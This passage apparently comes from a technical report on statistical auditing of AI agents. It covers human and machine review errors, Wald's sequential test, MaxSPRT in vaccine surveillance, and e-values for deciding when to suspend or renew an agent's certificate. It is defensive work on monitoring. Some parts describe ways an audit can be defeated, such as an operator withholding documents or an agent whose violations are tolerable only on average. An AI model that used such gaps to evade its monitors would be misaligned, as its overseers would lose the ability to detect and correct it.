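A second lawyer can check every finding with little extra work, because there are only 10 to 15 a month. If she rejects 90% of the false findings and confirms 95% of the correct ones, the observed rates become about 1 in 790 and 1 in 280, and a single look needs fewer than 7,000 reviews. This assumes that she doesn't repeat the first lawyer's mistakes, but she probably will if both are missing the same contract.

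The auditor can also solve the formula for the true rate, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With 12 findings in 1,800 reviews, the corrected rate is about 1 in 480. It would be 1 in 220 if the false-positive rate were 0.3% instead of 0.5%, and below zero if the false-positive rate were 0.7%. The auditor would have to test the reviewer on about 19,000 actions already known to be lawful to estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a weak judge.

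The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the audit as when they were measured, which may not be true when the agent takes on a new kind of task. *ScopeBench* (2026), which measures whether agents stay within their authorised scope, uses this correction for a judge that flags too much. It presents the corrected figures only as a sensitivity analysis, which seems appropriate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the test's threshold stricter to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. This protects the error guarantee but requires more data.

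### Machine screening with human decisions

In the first remedy, a program screens the actions and humans decide. Suppose the screen has the error rates in the table. It labels all 66,667 actions on the day's closed list and flags about 545 if the agent is at the intolerable rate, or 386 if it is at the tolerable rate. Reviewers read 30 flagged actions and 30 unflagged ones, chosen at random. To estimate the total number of violations, the auditor multiplies the share of violations in each sample by the size of the group it came from and adds the two results.

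Sampling from the flagged group can reveal a bad agent quickly. At the intolerable rate, about 39% of the flagged actions are unlawful. A tolerable agent could have at most 67 violations that day, so at most 12% of the 545 flagged actions would be unlawful, and the 30 sampled from them would include nine or more violations less than 1% of the time. An agent at the intolerable rate produces that many on nearly nine days in ten. With 60 uniform draws, it produces the two violations needed for suspension on only about 2% of days. An auditor who checks every day would still need thresholds that account for repeated testing.

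The sample includes unflagged actions because the screen misses some violations. *Catching One in Five* points out that a judge that flags nothing gives no upper limit on the true violation rate without independent human data. Reviewing the unflagged group slows renewal. If flagged violations make up 0.08% of all actions, the auditor has to rule out another 0.32% among the unflagged ones. That takes 935 lawful reviews in a row, or about 31 days at 30 a day, even before she allows for uncertainty about the flagged group.

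This remedy works even with a poor screen, as long as the draws from both groups are random and the human decisions are correct. Correct decisions are harder to reach here than in a uniform sample, because lawful actions that a program flags tend to look suspicious to people too. If reviewers wrongly judged 10% of those actions unlawful, an agent at the tolerable rate would appear to commit 1.5 violations per 1,000 actions.

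### Correcting machine labels with a small human sample

The second remedy, prediction-powered inference, keeps the uniform human sample and uses the machine's labels to make the estimate more precise. The machine labels all 2,000,000 actions in the month, and humans label a random 1,800 of them. The auditor then compares how often the machine flags actions in the human sample with how often it flags them overall, and adjusts the rate of unlawful actions found by humans for the difference.

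Suppose the humans find five violations, a rate of 1 in 360. The machine flagged ten of those 1,800 actions, but it flagged 0.82% of the whole month's actions, which would be 14.7 in a typical sample of 1,800. The sample therefore happened to contain 4.7 fewer flagged actions than expected. The PPI++ method adds a fraction of this shortfall to the violation count, using the fraction that gives the most precise estimate. With these error rates the best fraction is about 0.39, so the corrected count is 5 + 0.39 × 4.7 = 6.8, or about 1 in 260.

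The gain depends mostly on the machine's false positives. At the intolerable rate, the machine's labels make the 1,800 human reviews as informative as about 2,600 reviews without the machine. If the auditor added the whole shortfall instead of 0.39 of it, the reviews would be only as informative as about 1,240, and she would do better to ignore the labels. With a false-positive rate of 0.05% and the best fraction of the shortfall added, they would be as informative as about 5,800.

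Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method doesn't need the machine's error rates in advance, because the human sample shows its errors on the same actions. It assumes the human sample is random and the human labels are correct. If the lawyers share a bias, the corrected estimate is biased in the same way.

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, extend the idea to tests that an auditor can check at any time. The evidence against the certificate starts at 1, and each action multiplies it by a factor, say 1.5 for an unlawful action and 0.9995 for a lawful one. A random draw decides whether a human reads the action. If nobody reads it, the machine's label determines the factor. If a human does, the factor is

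(human's factor − (1 − q) × machine's factor) / q

where q is the chance that the action went to a human. With q = 0.5, an unlawful action that the machine overlooked multiplies the evidence by about 2 instead of 1.5, which makes up for similar actions that no human read. A lawful action that the machine flagged multiplies it by about 0.5. On average the factor is the same as if humans had read everything, so the test stays valid even if the machine is poor.

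This has a drawback when human labels are scarce. To keep the evidence from turning negative, q must be at least 1 minus the smallest possible factor divided by the largest. If the factor for an unlawful action is twice the factor for a lawful one, humans have to read at least half of all actions. In the example audit they read 0.09%, so the largest factor could exceed the smallest by only about 0.09%. Csillag and colleagues report that their method did well with 100 to 1,000 times fewer expensive labels in several experiments, but one of the main experiments concerned diabetes, which is far more common than a violation that occurs in 1 in 1,000 actions.

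### Judgments that arrive late

Sometimes a reviewer can't tell for months whether an action was lawful. A customer may complain in the autumn that she withdrew her consent in the spring, or a court may later rule on a disputed practice. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this delay the blind period and simulates delays of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 card transactions. Signals that don't require knowing which transactions were fraudulent, such as shifts in the mix of transactions, always detected a change in the kind of transaction, but they showed nothing when the transactions looked the same and only their connection to fraud had changed. These signals would also miss an agent that keeps sending the same messages after customers have withdrawn consent.

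If the auditor waits for every answer, an agent at the intolerable rate could keep breaking the law, committing about 16,000 unlawful actions in 60 days. Leaving out undecided cases would bias the result, because a clearly lawful calendar entry takes a minute to decide while a possible violation may take weeks. The auditor can instead count pending cases as violations when considering renewal and as lawful when considering suspension. Suppose 1,800 reviews contain two violations and four pending cases. She can't renew, because the total could reach six and renewal allows at most two. She can't suspend either, because only two violations are certain and suspension needs seven.

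Pending cases need a deadline, or an operator could block suspension by withholding documents. After 30 days, for example, the panel could decide on the evidence it has and count any documents the operator failed to provide against the operator. If the panel reverses a decision because of later evidence, the auditor should record this, since reversals show how many violations the reviewers miss at first.

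### When flagged cases outnumber reviewers

If the reviewers tried to read every action that the screen flags at the tolerable rate, almost 9,800 cases would be waiting after a month, most of them lawful. Jin and colleagues predict this congestion when human review is the bottleneck.

*When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) examines when cases should go through a machine judge and when they should go straight to a human. A judge that wrongly passes a case uses up screening capacity without relieving the human reviewers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models the human reviewers as a queue and lets the threshold for sending them a case depend on the backlog and the algorithm's current reliability. A company deciding which cases to escalate can use such a rule directly. An auditor who changes the threshold must do so before each day's draw and record every action's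 chance of selection, because otherwise the estimated rate would rise and fall with the workload.

Reviewers may also respond to a backlog by reading faster. If this cut their sensitivity from 80% to 60% while the false-positive rate stayed at 0.5%, a single look would need about 1.7 times as many reviews to separate the two rates. Reading faster would then help only if reviewers got through more than about 1.7 times as many actions in the same time.

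## Wald's sequential test on sampled actions

The auditor wants to check each evening, after reviewers have judged the day's 60 actions, whether the record is strong enough to suspend the certificate or renew it. A test designed for a single look at the data doesn't allow this, because every extra look adds to the risk of error. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem while working on the testing of military equipment during the Second World War. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sequential Analysis*, inspectors already used double sampling, in which they drew a second sample only if the first was equivocal. Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), described in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), has no fixed stages, so the inspector decides after every observation whether to stop or take one more.

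### The running ratio and its two boundaries

The SPRT compares two possible violation rates for the agent, which in the example are the tolerable 1 in 1,000 and the intolerable 1 in 250. The auditor keeps a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record of sampled actions at the intolerable rate divided by its probability at the tolerable rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each violation multiplies it by 0.004 / 0.001 = 4, and each lawful action multiplies it by 0.996 / 0.999, or about 0.997.

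Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying. On the log scale, the auditor starts at 0, adds 1.386 for each violation and subtracts 0.0030 for each lawful action. Canceling one violation takes about 461 lawful actions, or nearly eight days of reviews.

Before starting, the auditor sets two boundaries from the error limits of 1% for a false alarm and 5% for a missed violation:

suspend when the log ratio reaches ln(0.95 / 0.01) = 4.55

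renew when it falls to ln(0.05 / 0.99) = −2.99

The auditor keeps sampling as long as the likelihood ratio stays between about 1/20 and 95.

The upper boundary limits false alarms because every record that ends in suspension is at least 95 times as probable at the intolerable rate as at the tolerable rate. At the intolerable rate, these records' probabilities add up to at most 1, so at the tolerable rate they add up to at most 1/95, or 1.05%. The same argument, applied to the records that end in renewal, limits missed violations to 5.05%. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the proof. The proof does not depend on the number of looks, so the auditor can check after every review or only in the evening.

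The two ceilings are slightly above the limits of 1% and 5% because Wald's boundaries are approximations. Stats Map's *sequential probability ratio test* notes that using these boundaries loosens the guarantees. An auditor who wants strict guarantees can use ratios of 100 and 1/20, which move the boundaries to 4.61 and −3.00. At the intolerable rate, she then needs about 20 more reviews on average.

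### A record that ends in suspension

Suppose the reviewers find six violations in the first 20 days.

| Violation | Found at review | Day | Log ratio afterwards | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 180 | 3 | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| 2nd | 402 | 7 | 1.57 | 4.8 |
| 3rd | 689 | 12 | 2.10 | 8.1 |
| 4th | 731 | 13 | 3.36 | 29 |
| 5th | 1,020 | 17 | 3.88 | 48 |
| 6th | 1,148 | 20 | 4.88 | 132 |

The log ratio is barely higher after the third violation than after the second, because the 286 lawful actions in between lowered it. The fourth violation comes 42 reviews after the third, so the net increase is much larger. The sixth takes the log ratio past 4.55, and the auditor suspends the certificate.

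If the reviewers had found nothing, the auditor could have renewed the certificate after 993 reviews, on day 17. A test with a single look at the data would need only 748 clean reviews. An agent has a 47% chance of a record that clean at the tolerable rate and a 5% chance at the intolerable rate, so the record is only 9.5 times as likely at the tolerable rate. The SPRT requires it to be about 20 times as likely.

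The boundaries can also be written as counts of violations, which are easier to use in the evening than logarithms. The single-look thresholds are beside them for comparison.

| Reviews | Renew, single look | Renew, SPRT | Suspend, single look | Suspend, SPRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | none possible | none possible | 2 or more | 4 or more |
| 600 | none possible | none possible | 4 or more | 5 or more |
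| 1,800 | 0–2 | 0–1 | 7 or more | 8 or more |
| 3,960 | 0–9 | 0–6 | 10 or more | 12 or more |

The SPRT is stricter in every row because the auditor may apply it at every row and on every evening between them.

### Average length and overshoot

Wald also showed that the average number of reviews equals the average log ratio at the end of the test divided by its average change per review. At the intolerable rate, the change per review is 0.004 × 1.386 − 0.996 × 0.0030, or about +0.00255. The log ratio ends at 4.55 in 95% of cases and at −2.99 in the other 5%, which averages 4.18, so the test takes about 1,640 reviews, or 27 days. At the tolerable rate, the change is about −0.00162 per review and the average end point is −2.91, so the test takes about 1,800 reviews, or 30 days.

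A fixed sample of 4,000 reviews with suspension at ten violations meets the same limits, with a 0.8% chance of a false alarm and a 4.3% chance of a missed violation, but it takes more than twice as long.

The formula assumes that the log ratio lands exactly on a boundary, but it hardly ever does at the upper one. A violation adds 1.386, so the log ratio can jump from just below 4.55 to almost 5.94. The excess over the boundary is called overshoot. It was 0.33 in the record above, and it averages about 0.5 at the intolerable rate. There is almost no overshoot at the lower boundary, because a lawful action lowers the log ratio by only 0.0030.

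Because of overshoot, the auditor suspends on stronger evidence than the boundary requires, so the true chance of a false alarm is about 0.6% instead of 1%. She also waits longer for that evidence. At the intolerable rate, the test takes an average of about 1,830 reviews by exact calculation, three days more than Wald's approximation gives. At the tolerable rate, the average hardly changes.

### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

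Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error probabilities as low as the SPRT's can need fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. The MIT lecture notes call this result unexpectedly strong. Even a test that takes longer at one rate cannot finish sooner on average at the other without raising an error probability.

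The theorem applies only when the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, and the true rate is one of the two that the auditor chose. It concerns the average length of a test, so a particular test can still run far longer than one with a fixed sample.

The test's optimality also refers to its actual error probabilities. The example's boundaries give the shortest average test for a false-alarm risk of 0.6%, but the auditor would accept 1%. She could lower the upper boundary to about 4.1, which would raise the risk to 1% and save roughly 170 reviews at the intolerable rate.

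### Testing agents before release

Developers can save in the same way when they check a new version of an agent, since every trial run costs money. In Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* (2026), a technical report with accompanying software, a developer runs the agent repeatedly on a test scenario. The verdict is pass if the whole confidence interval for the agent's pass rate lies at or above the required rate, fail if the whole interval lies below it, and inconclusive otherwise.

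Bhardwaj describes an agent that passes 90% of its trials when the required rate is 85%. The verdict is inconclusive with 50 or 100 trials and a pass with 200. A developer who kept adding trials until the confidence interval lay entirely above 85% would make the same mistake as the auditor who runs a fixed-date test every evening. AgentAssay's sequential option avoids this mistake by using Wald's boundaries.

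Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test needs an average of 52 trials to tell a 90% pass rate from an 80% one if the agent is fine, and 34 if it has become worse, against 109 for a fixed sample. His own formulas give about 54 in both cases, so the test saves about half the trials, not the two thirds his figures imply for an agent that has become worse.

In Bhardwaj's experiments the SPRT ended after 22 trials every time, compared with 100 for the fixed sample. The agents passed every trial, so 22 is the number of consecutive passes needed to clear an agent, like the 993 clean reviews in the audit. The experiments show how quickly a developer can clear a good agent, but not how often the test catches a bad one. He says experiments with deliberately worsened agents are still in preparation.

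### Rates between and outside the chosen two

An agent's true rate will seldom be exactly 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 250. At about 1 in 462, the effects of violations and lawful actions on the log ratio cancel out, so it has no average drift toward either boundary and the test tends to run longer. University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution* shows this pattern for many pairs of rates. In a test of 1 in 200 against 1 in 50, with error limits of 5% and 10%, the average length is 244 observations at the lower rate, 185 at the higher rate, and 309 at a rate between them.

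In the running example, the test takes about 3,500 reviews on average, or 58 days, for an agent with a violation rate of 1 in 500. The auditor eventually renews such an agent's certificate about 73% of the time, which the error limits permit. On day 66, when a test with a single look would have reached a decision, about 30% of these agents would still be undecided, and about 3% would be after six months. About 5% of tests at the tolerable rate and 7% at the intolerable rate are also still open on day 66.

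The auditor might impose a deadline of day 66 on these open cases. If she then suspended every undecided agent, the chance of a false alarm would rise from under 1% to about 5.5%. If she instead renewed them all, the chance of a missed violation would rise to about 12%.

The auditor does better to build the deadline into the boundaries. Lorden's 2-SPRT of 1976, listed in the literature section of Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, uses a third rate between the tolerable and intolerable ones. In the example, this could be 1 in 462. The auditor would suspend when the record is 100 times as probable under this rate as under the tolerable rate, and renew when it is 20 times as probable under this rate as under the intolerable rate. The boundaries then converge, so the test always ends within about 7,000 reviews, or 117 days. But an agent with a spotless record has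 to wait for 1,628 reviews before renewal instead of 993.

Rates outside the chosen pair cause less trouble, and errors become rarer. An agent that breaks the law once in 10,000 actions reaches renewal after about 1,040 reviews on average, and one that breaks it once in 50 is suspended after about 205. An SPRT with 1 in 50 as its intolerable rate would catch the second agent sooner, after about 130 reviews, but the auditor would have to guess in advance how bad the agent might be.

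### When the draws are not what the test assumes

The SPRT figures assume that violations arrive one at a time, with the same chance at every review. Drawing single actions at random from a closed list comes close to meeting this assumption, but drawing whole tasks does not.

Suppose the auditor samples whole tasks of 40 actions, and the agent's violations come in groups of four. An agent at the tolerable rate then has violations in 1% of its tasks. Four violations within the first 333 reviews are enough for suspension, so the agent would lose its certificate if even one of the first eight tasks contained violations. This happens 7.7% of the time, within the first week, although the test is supposed to have a total false-alarm risk of 1%.

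Reviewers' mistakes cause a similar problem. If false findings make an agent's violation rate appear to be 0.58% when it is actually at the tolerable rate, an auditor who left the test's boundaries unchanged would almost certainly suspend the agent, after about 1,000 reviews on average.

The violation rate may also change during the test. Bhardwaj lists this among the threats to his results, because a provider may update the underlying model during a run. Tests based on e-processes, which stay valid whenever one stops, can handle a changing rate as long as it remains tolerable.

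### After the test ends

The SPRT ends with a decision, but a renewed certificate continues, and the developer may replace the model the next day. The auditor could start a new test after each renewal, but the 1% limit on false alarms applies to each test separately, so the risk accumulates. At the tolerable rate a test takes about 30 days, so there would be about 12 a year. With a false-alarm risk of 0.6% in each, the agent would have about a 7% chance of being wrongly suspended within the year. At the full 1% limit, the chance would be about 11%.

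AgentAssay offers a warm start, which begins the new test below zero on the strength of the agent's past record, to save trials. Bhardwaj notes that the error guarantee holds only if the earlier results came from the same version or a very similar one, and that otherwise the risk can grow exponentially with the size of the head start. In the example, starting a new version's test at −1 because of its predecessor's record would raise the chance of missing an intolerable rate from 5% to as much as 14%.

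Continuing the first test without a lower boundary has the same weakness, because evidence from every lawful month would offset evidence from a later bad one. Methods for detecting a rise in unlawful actions need a different design that keeps evidence of past good conduct from accumulating.

### MaxSPRT and vaccine surveillance

Regulators of medicines also have to monitor products after release. Statisticians saw that the SPRT suited this kind of work even before regulators had the tests they now use. According to *Sequential probability ratio test* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed that the SPRT could have helped to identify Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered his patients, well before investigators did.

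With a new vaccine, nobody knows in advance how large an increase in side effects to look for. Kulldorff and colleagues published a version of the test for this situation in 2011, the maximised SPRT or MaxSPRT. It replaces the fixed alternative with whichever higher rate fits the data best. If c is the number of events observed and u the number expected at the normal rate, the log ratio for c greater than u is

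c × ln(c / u) − (c − u)

and otherwise it is zero. In the record of six violations in 1,148 reviews, the auditor would expect 1.148 at the tolerable rate. The best-fitting rate is 1 in 191, and the log ratio is 6 × ln(6 / 1.148) − 4.852 = 5.07. The ordinary SPRT gave 4.88, because 1 in 250 fits the record a little less well.

Picking the best-fitting rate after seeing the data inflates the ratio, so Wald's boundary no longer keeps the risk of a false signal at the chosen level. One violation among the first three reviews would take the log ratio past 4.55. For an agent at the tolerable rate, this happens 0.3% of the time, which would use up nearly a third of the 1% allowance. Users of MaxSPRT instead decide in advance how long the surveillance will last and compute a threshold that keeps the total risk of a false signal over that period at the chosen level. Some have also required at least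 two or three events before any signal.

MaxSPRT's threshold depends on an analysis plan fixed in advance. OHDSI (2024), a research network that studies health records, calls this requirement very inconvenient in its slides on vaccine surveillance. An auditor would have the same problem if the operator doubled the agent's workload halfway through the year. MaxSPRT also has no lower boundary, so the auditor could use it to suspend a certificate but would need another test to renew one.

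The United States has used the method on a large scale. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes a system of the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project sponsored by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The system was first used to monitor a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents. Eight health plans updated their data every week, and analysts ran MaxSPRT on the combined data. Leite (2018) later found 31 such near real-time systems, mainly in the US. Of these, 44% used the form of MaxSPRT above, and 24% used a binomial form.

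The Datalink also monitored the combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (MMRV), which spares a child one injection. The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices had stated a preference for MMRV over separate vaccines in 2007. The surveillance then produced a signal for febrile seizures (convulsions brought on by fever).

A signal means that the count has crossed the threshold, but it doesn't show that the vaccine is the cause. The children who receive the vaccine may differ, for example in age, from the children used to calculate the expected figure. Leite found that only 75% of the surveillance studies dealt with such differences. Auditing an agent is easier in this respect because the auditor compares a random sample with a fixed limit and needs no comparison group.

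For MMRV, the follow-up compared children given the combined vaccine with children given separate injections. The committee first heard preliminary evidence of an increased risk, according to *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income countries*. In 2008 it dropped its preference in response to surveillance data from the CDC and the manufacturer, Merck, according to *Varicella vaccination in Europe*. MMRV remained available.

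The estimates fairly consistently showed a rise in risk but differed on its size. One comparison found 4.3 extra cases per 10,000 doses in the second week after vaccination, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 5.6. *Real-World Safety of Concurrent Measles–Mumps–Rubella and Varicella Vaccination in Korean Infants* gives a similar US figure of one extra case per 2,300 to 2,600 doses and describes the risk as nearly doubled. A retrospective cohort study found a risk three to four times as high over a slightly different period.

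The expert panel in *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases* considered the same increase in seizures, judged that the benefits greatly outweighed it, and recommended MMRV as the first dose for young children.

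## E-values and confidence sequences: evidence that can be checked at any time

Wald's test ends when the likelihood ratio reaches a boundary, but the certificate usually continues after that. The auditor needs a measure of evidence that she can check every evening and carry into the next month, even if the agent's violation rate has changed. E-values were developed for this purpose. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis.

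### Evidence as the return on a bet

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains e-values with a betting game. Suppose a sceptic doubts that the agent's violation rate is as low as 1 in 1,000. Before each review she can buy a ticket for $1 that pays $4 if the action is unlawful and about $0.997 if it is lawful. If the rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the ticket pays 0.001 × 4 + 0.999 × 0.997 ≈ $1 on average, so the bet is fair. On average, she gains money if the rate is higher and loses money if it is lower.

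A bettor starts with $1 and puts all her money into tickets at every review. If she has $100 after a few weeks, either she was very lucky or the odds were wrong. The payout of one ticket is an e-value. Her running total is an e-process, which means it is an e-value whenever she stops, even if she decides when to stop by looking at the total.

Jean Ville studied such betting totals in 1939, but the names "e-value" and "e-process" are only about five years old, according to Ramdas and Wang's *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2024). The statistician Glenn Shafer argued for betting as a way to explain statistical results in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019).

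Many tickets would be fair at a violation rate of 1 in 1,000. One of them pays $1,000 for a violation and nothing for a lawful action. At the intolerable rate of 1 in 250, it pays $4 on average, far more than the first ticket, but the sceptic would be bankrupt after the first lawful action. Ramdas and colleagues therefore recommend the bet with the highest expected logarithm of the payout, which makes the sceptic's money grow fastest in the long run. Against an agent at 1 in 250, that is the ticket paying $4 or $0.997, and the sceptic's money typically doubles about every 270 reviews.

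Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, objects that Shafer's approach allows uncountably many betting scores and argues that researchers need a reason, tied to the study's goals, for choosing one. He also asks for examples in which the sampling model's assumptions are uncertain. The two rates specified in the certificate largely resolve the first objection because they determine the bet. Uncertainty about the sampling model matters less when the auditor draws the sample herself, although she still has to trust the list of actions she draws from and the reviewers who judge them.

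Suppose that 1 in 200 certified agents is at the intolerable rate and the rest are at the tolerable rate. An agent whose record has an e-value of exactly 100 then has about a one in three chance of being at the intolerable rate. An e-value of 100 therefore doesn't mean that the agent has a 99% chance of being bad.

### Why the total rarely reaches 100 by luck

By Ville's inequality, if the agent's rate is tolerable, the chance that the sceptic's money ever reaches $100 is at most 1%.

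Suppose the sceptic stops betting when she reaches $100 or after n reviews, whichever comes first. No ticket has an average payout above its price, so she has at most $1 on average when she stops. Her money is never negative, so if she reaches $100 with probability P, her average is at least 100 × P dollars. P is therefore at most 1/100. This is true for every n, so it is also true if the number of reviews has no limit.

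The auditor can therefore check the e-process after every review and suspend the certificate when it reaches 100, while keeping her total risk of a false alarm within 1%. A threshold of 20 limits the risk to 5%. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies that compared two groups and checked the data 100 times. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced false positives in 37.6% of the studies, while their e-value procedure produced them in 2.2%, within its limit of 5%.

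### What the SPRT's ratio can tolerate

The factors 4 and 0.997 come from Wald's likelihood ratio, so the SPRT's ratio equals the sceptic's money. The betting interpretation shows that the ratio remains valid under weaker assumptions than Wald made. The proof requires only that each ticket's average payout is at most $1, given everything that has happened so far. The violation rate can change over time, and violations can depend on one another.

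At a rate of 1 in 2,000, for example, the average payout is $0.9985. The test therefore stays valid if the agent's rate varies, even in response to earlier findings, as long as it never exceeds 1 in 1,000. Ramdas and Wang show that for hypotheses of this type, the likelihood ratio set at the limit is also valid for every lower rate, and that it has the highest expected logarithm of any e-value under the chosen alternative.

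The guarantee doesn't cover an agent whose rate is tolerable only on average. If the agent spends 15 days at 1 in 500 and the next 15 without violations, it averages 1 in 1,000 for the month, but the e-process has about a 2.4% chance of reaching 100 during the first 15 days. A daily audit with early suspension tests a daily limit, so an authority should say whether its limit applies every day or to a monthly average.

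The betting form also allows partial scores. Ramdas and Wang describe bets on any quantity between 0 and 1 whose mean has an upper limit. Each observation multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ(Z − μ), where Z is the observed value, μ is the limit on its mean and λ is the size of the bet. With μ = 0.001 and λ = 3.003, a violation (Z = 1) multiplies the evidence by 4 and a lawful action (Z = 0) multiplies it by 0.997, as before. If a panel splits evenly on an unsettled point of law, the auditor could score the action as 0.5, which multiplies the evidence by about 2.5. The hypothesis would then be that the average score is at most 0.001, and the certificate would have to define the limit that way.

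### Betting against an intolerable rate

To renew a certificate, the auditor needs evidence that the violation rate isn't intolerable. She can get it from a separate e-process that starts at 1 and tests the hypothesis that the rate is 1 in 250 or higher. If the e-process reaches 20, she can renew with at most a 5% risk of error.

The fastest bet is that there will be no violations. Each lawful action then multiplies the evidence by 1/0.996, and the e-process reaches 20 after 748 clean reviews, the same number that a single-look test requires. But one violation multiplies the evidence by zero, and the evidence stays at zero however well the agent behaves afterwards. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it.

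The auditor can bet on the tolerable rate instead. Each lawful action multiplies the evidence by 0.999/0.996, or about 1.003, and each violation divides it by four. This e-process is the inverse of the SPRT's ratio. The evidence reaches 20 after 997 reviews with no violations, and each violation adds about 461 to the number of clean reviews needed. The auditor can also bet on a rate in between, or put half of the starting money on no violations and half on the tolerable rate.

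| Bet | Reviews needed with no violations | With one | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violations | 748 | never | never | never |
| 1 in 2,000 | 854 | 1,448 | 2,042 | 2,636 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 997 | 1,459 | 1,920 | 2,382 |
| Half on none, half on 1 in 1,000 | 831 | 1,689 | 2,151 | 2,613 |

The best choice of bet depends on the violation rate the auditor expects. An agent at the tolerable rate has only a 47% chance of passing 748 reviews without a violation, so betting on a perfect record is a poor plan for such an agent. The auditor has to choose each bet before the reviews it applies to. She can change it for future reviews, but she can't pick the best row of the table after seeing the record.

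An e-value of 20 rules out only that the violation rate was intolerable throughout the reviews. Suppose an agent commits no violations in the first 800 reviews, and then an update raises its rate to 1 in 250. The bet on the tolerable rate will still reach 20 if the next 197 reviews are clean, which has a 45% chance at the new rate. The auditor could then easily renew the certificate of an agent whose rate has become intolerable.

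### Hedging over many possible rates

When the auditor tests whether the rate is tolerable, she doesn't know how high an intolerable rate would be. She can divide the sceptic's starting dollar among bets on different intolerable rates and add up the results. The total is still an e-process, because a sum of fair bets is fair. This is the method of mixtures, which goes back to Ville and Wald.

Suppose the auditor puts 50 cents on a rate of 1 in 250, and 25 cents each on 1 in 500 and 1 in 50. If the reviewers find three violations among the first 60 actions, a bet of the whole dollar on 1 in 250 has a value of only 54, which isn't enough to suspend the agent. The mixture has a value of about 700, nearly all of it from the bet on 1 in 50, so she can suspend the agent on the first day.

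The mixture builds evidence more slowly than the single bet on 1 in 250 when the agent's violation rate is near that value. With six violations in 1,148 reviews, the single bet's e-value reaches 132, which is enough to suspend the certificate. The mixture's e-value reaches only 71, so suspension has to wait for a seventh violation, which takes 250 more reviews on average at the intolerable rate. The mixture's e-value is always at least half the single bet's, so the delay at that rate is roughly four or five days at worst.

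The auditor can also estimate the violation rate from the reviews so far and bet on that estimate at the next review. This plug-in method resembles MaxSPRT, but the auditor fixes each bet before she sees the next result, so she can use the ordinary threshold of 100. She shouldn't bet on the raw estimate, because after 50 clean reviews it is zero, and the next violation would reduce the accumulated evidence to zero. Ramdas and colleagues report that slightly smoothing the estimate usually solves the problem.

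### Confidence sequences

An authority may want to know the likely range of the violation rate, not only whether it has crossed a limit. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true rate 95% of the time if the auditor calculates it once, on a day fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with at most a 5% chance that any of them will ever miss the true rate, so the auditor can publish a new interval every evening.

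To build a confidence sequence, the auditor uses the same record to run an e-process against every possible rate. She drops each rate whose e-process reaches 20 and keeps the others. By Ville's inequality, the chance that she ever drops the true rate is at most 5%.

The table does this for the record of six violations in 20 days. The bets use a smooth mixture over all rates, whose average is about 1 in 500. The ordinary intervals are exact binomial intervals.

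| Day | Reviews | Violations | 95% confidence sequence | Ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 1 | 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 48 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54 |
| 10 | 600 | 2 | 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 83 |
| 15 | 900 | 4 | 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 71 | 1 in 825 to 1 in 88 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 6 | 1 in 920 to 1 in 73 | 1 in 540 to 1 in 92 |

The confidence sequence is wider than the ordinary interval on every day. On day 15, the ordinary interval already lies above the tolerable rate, while the confidence sequence still includes it. By day 20, both exclude it. But this is evidence at the 95% level, and the example's 1% limit on false alarms requires 99%.

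This confidence sequence assumes a constant rate. If an update changes the rate, there may be no single rate that fits the whole record, and the auditor may eventually drop every candidate, which would be a late sign of the change.

### Multiplying evidence over time and averaging it between auditors

Suppose the e-values against a tolerable rate are 5 in January, 8 in February and 3 in March, each calculated from that month's reviews alone. The auditor may multiply them to get 120, which is enough to suspend. This is like a gambler betting January's winnings in February. Multiplying is allowed if each month's e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the results of earlier months, which is true here because each month's sample is a new random draw. The auditor may also continue because January's result looked interesting, or use that result to change her bets for February.

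One e-process run for the whole year has a total false-alarm risk of at most 1%, unlike a series of SPRTs, but it reacts slowly if violations rise after a long lawful record.

Two auditors who review the same 60 actions cannot validly multiply their e-values, because they would count the same violation twice. For an agent at the tolerable rate, the expected product would grow by about 0.9% per review and exceed 200 after 600 reviews. The auditors can average their e-values instead, because an average of e-values is always an e-value, however strongly they depend on each other. If one auditor has an e-value of 60 and the other has 180, perhaps because they used different bets, the average is 120 and justifies suspension. Ramdas and colleagues cite a result by Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang that, if nothing is known about the dependence, averaging is essentially the only symmetric method worth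 using.

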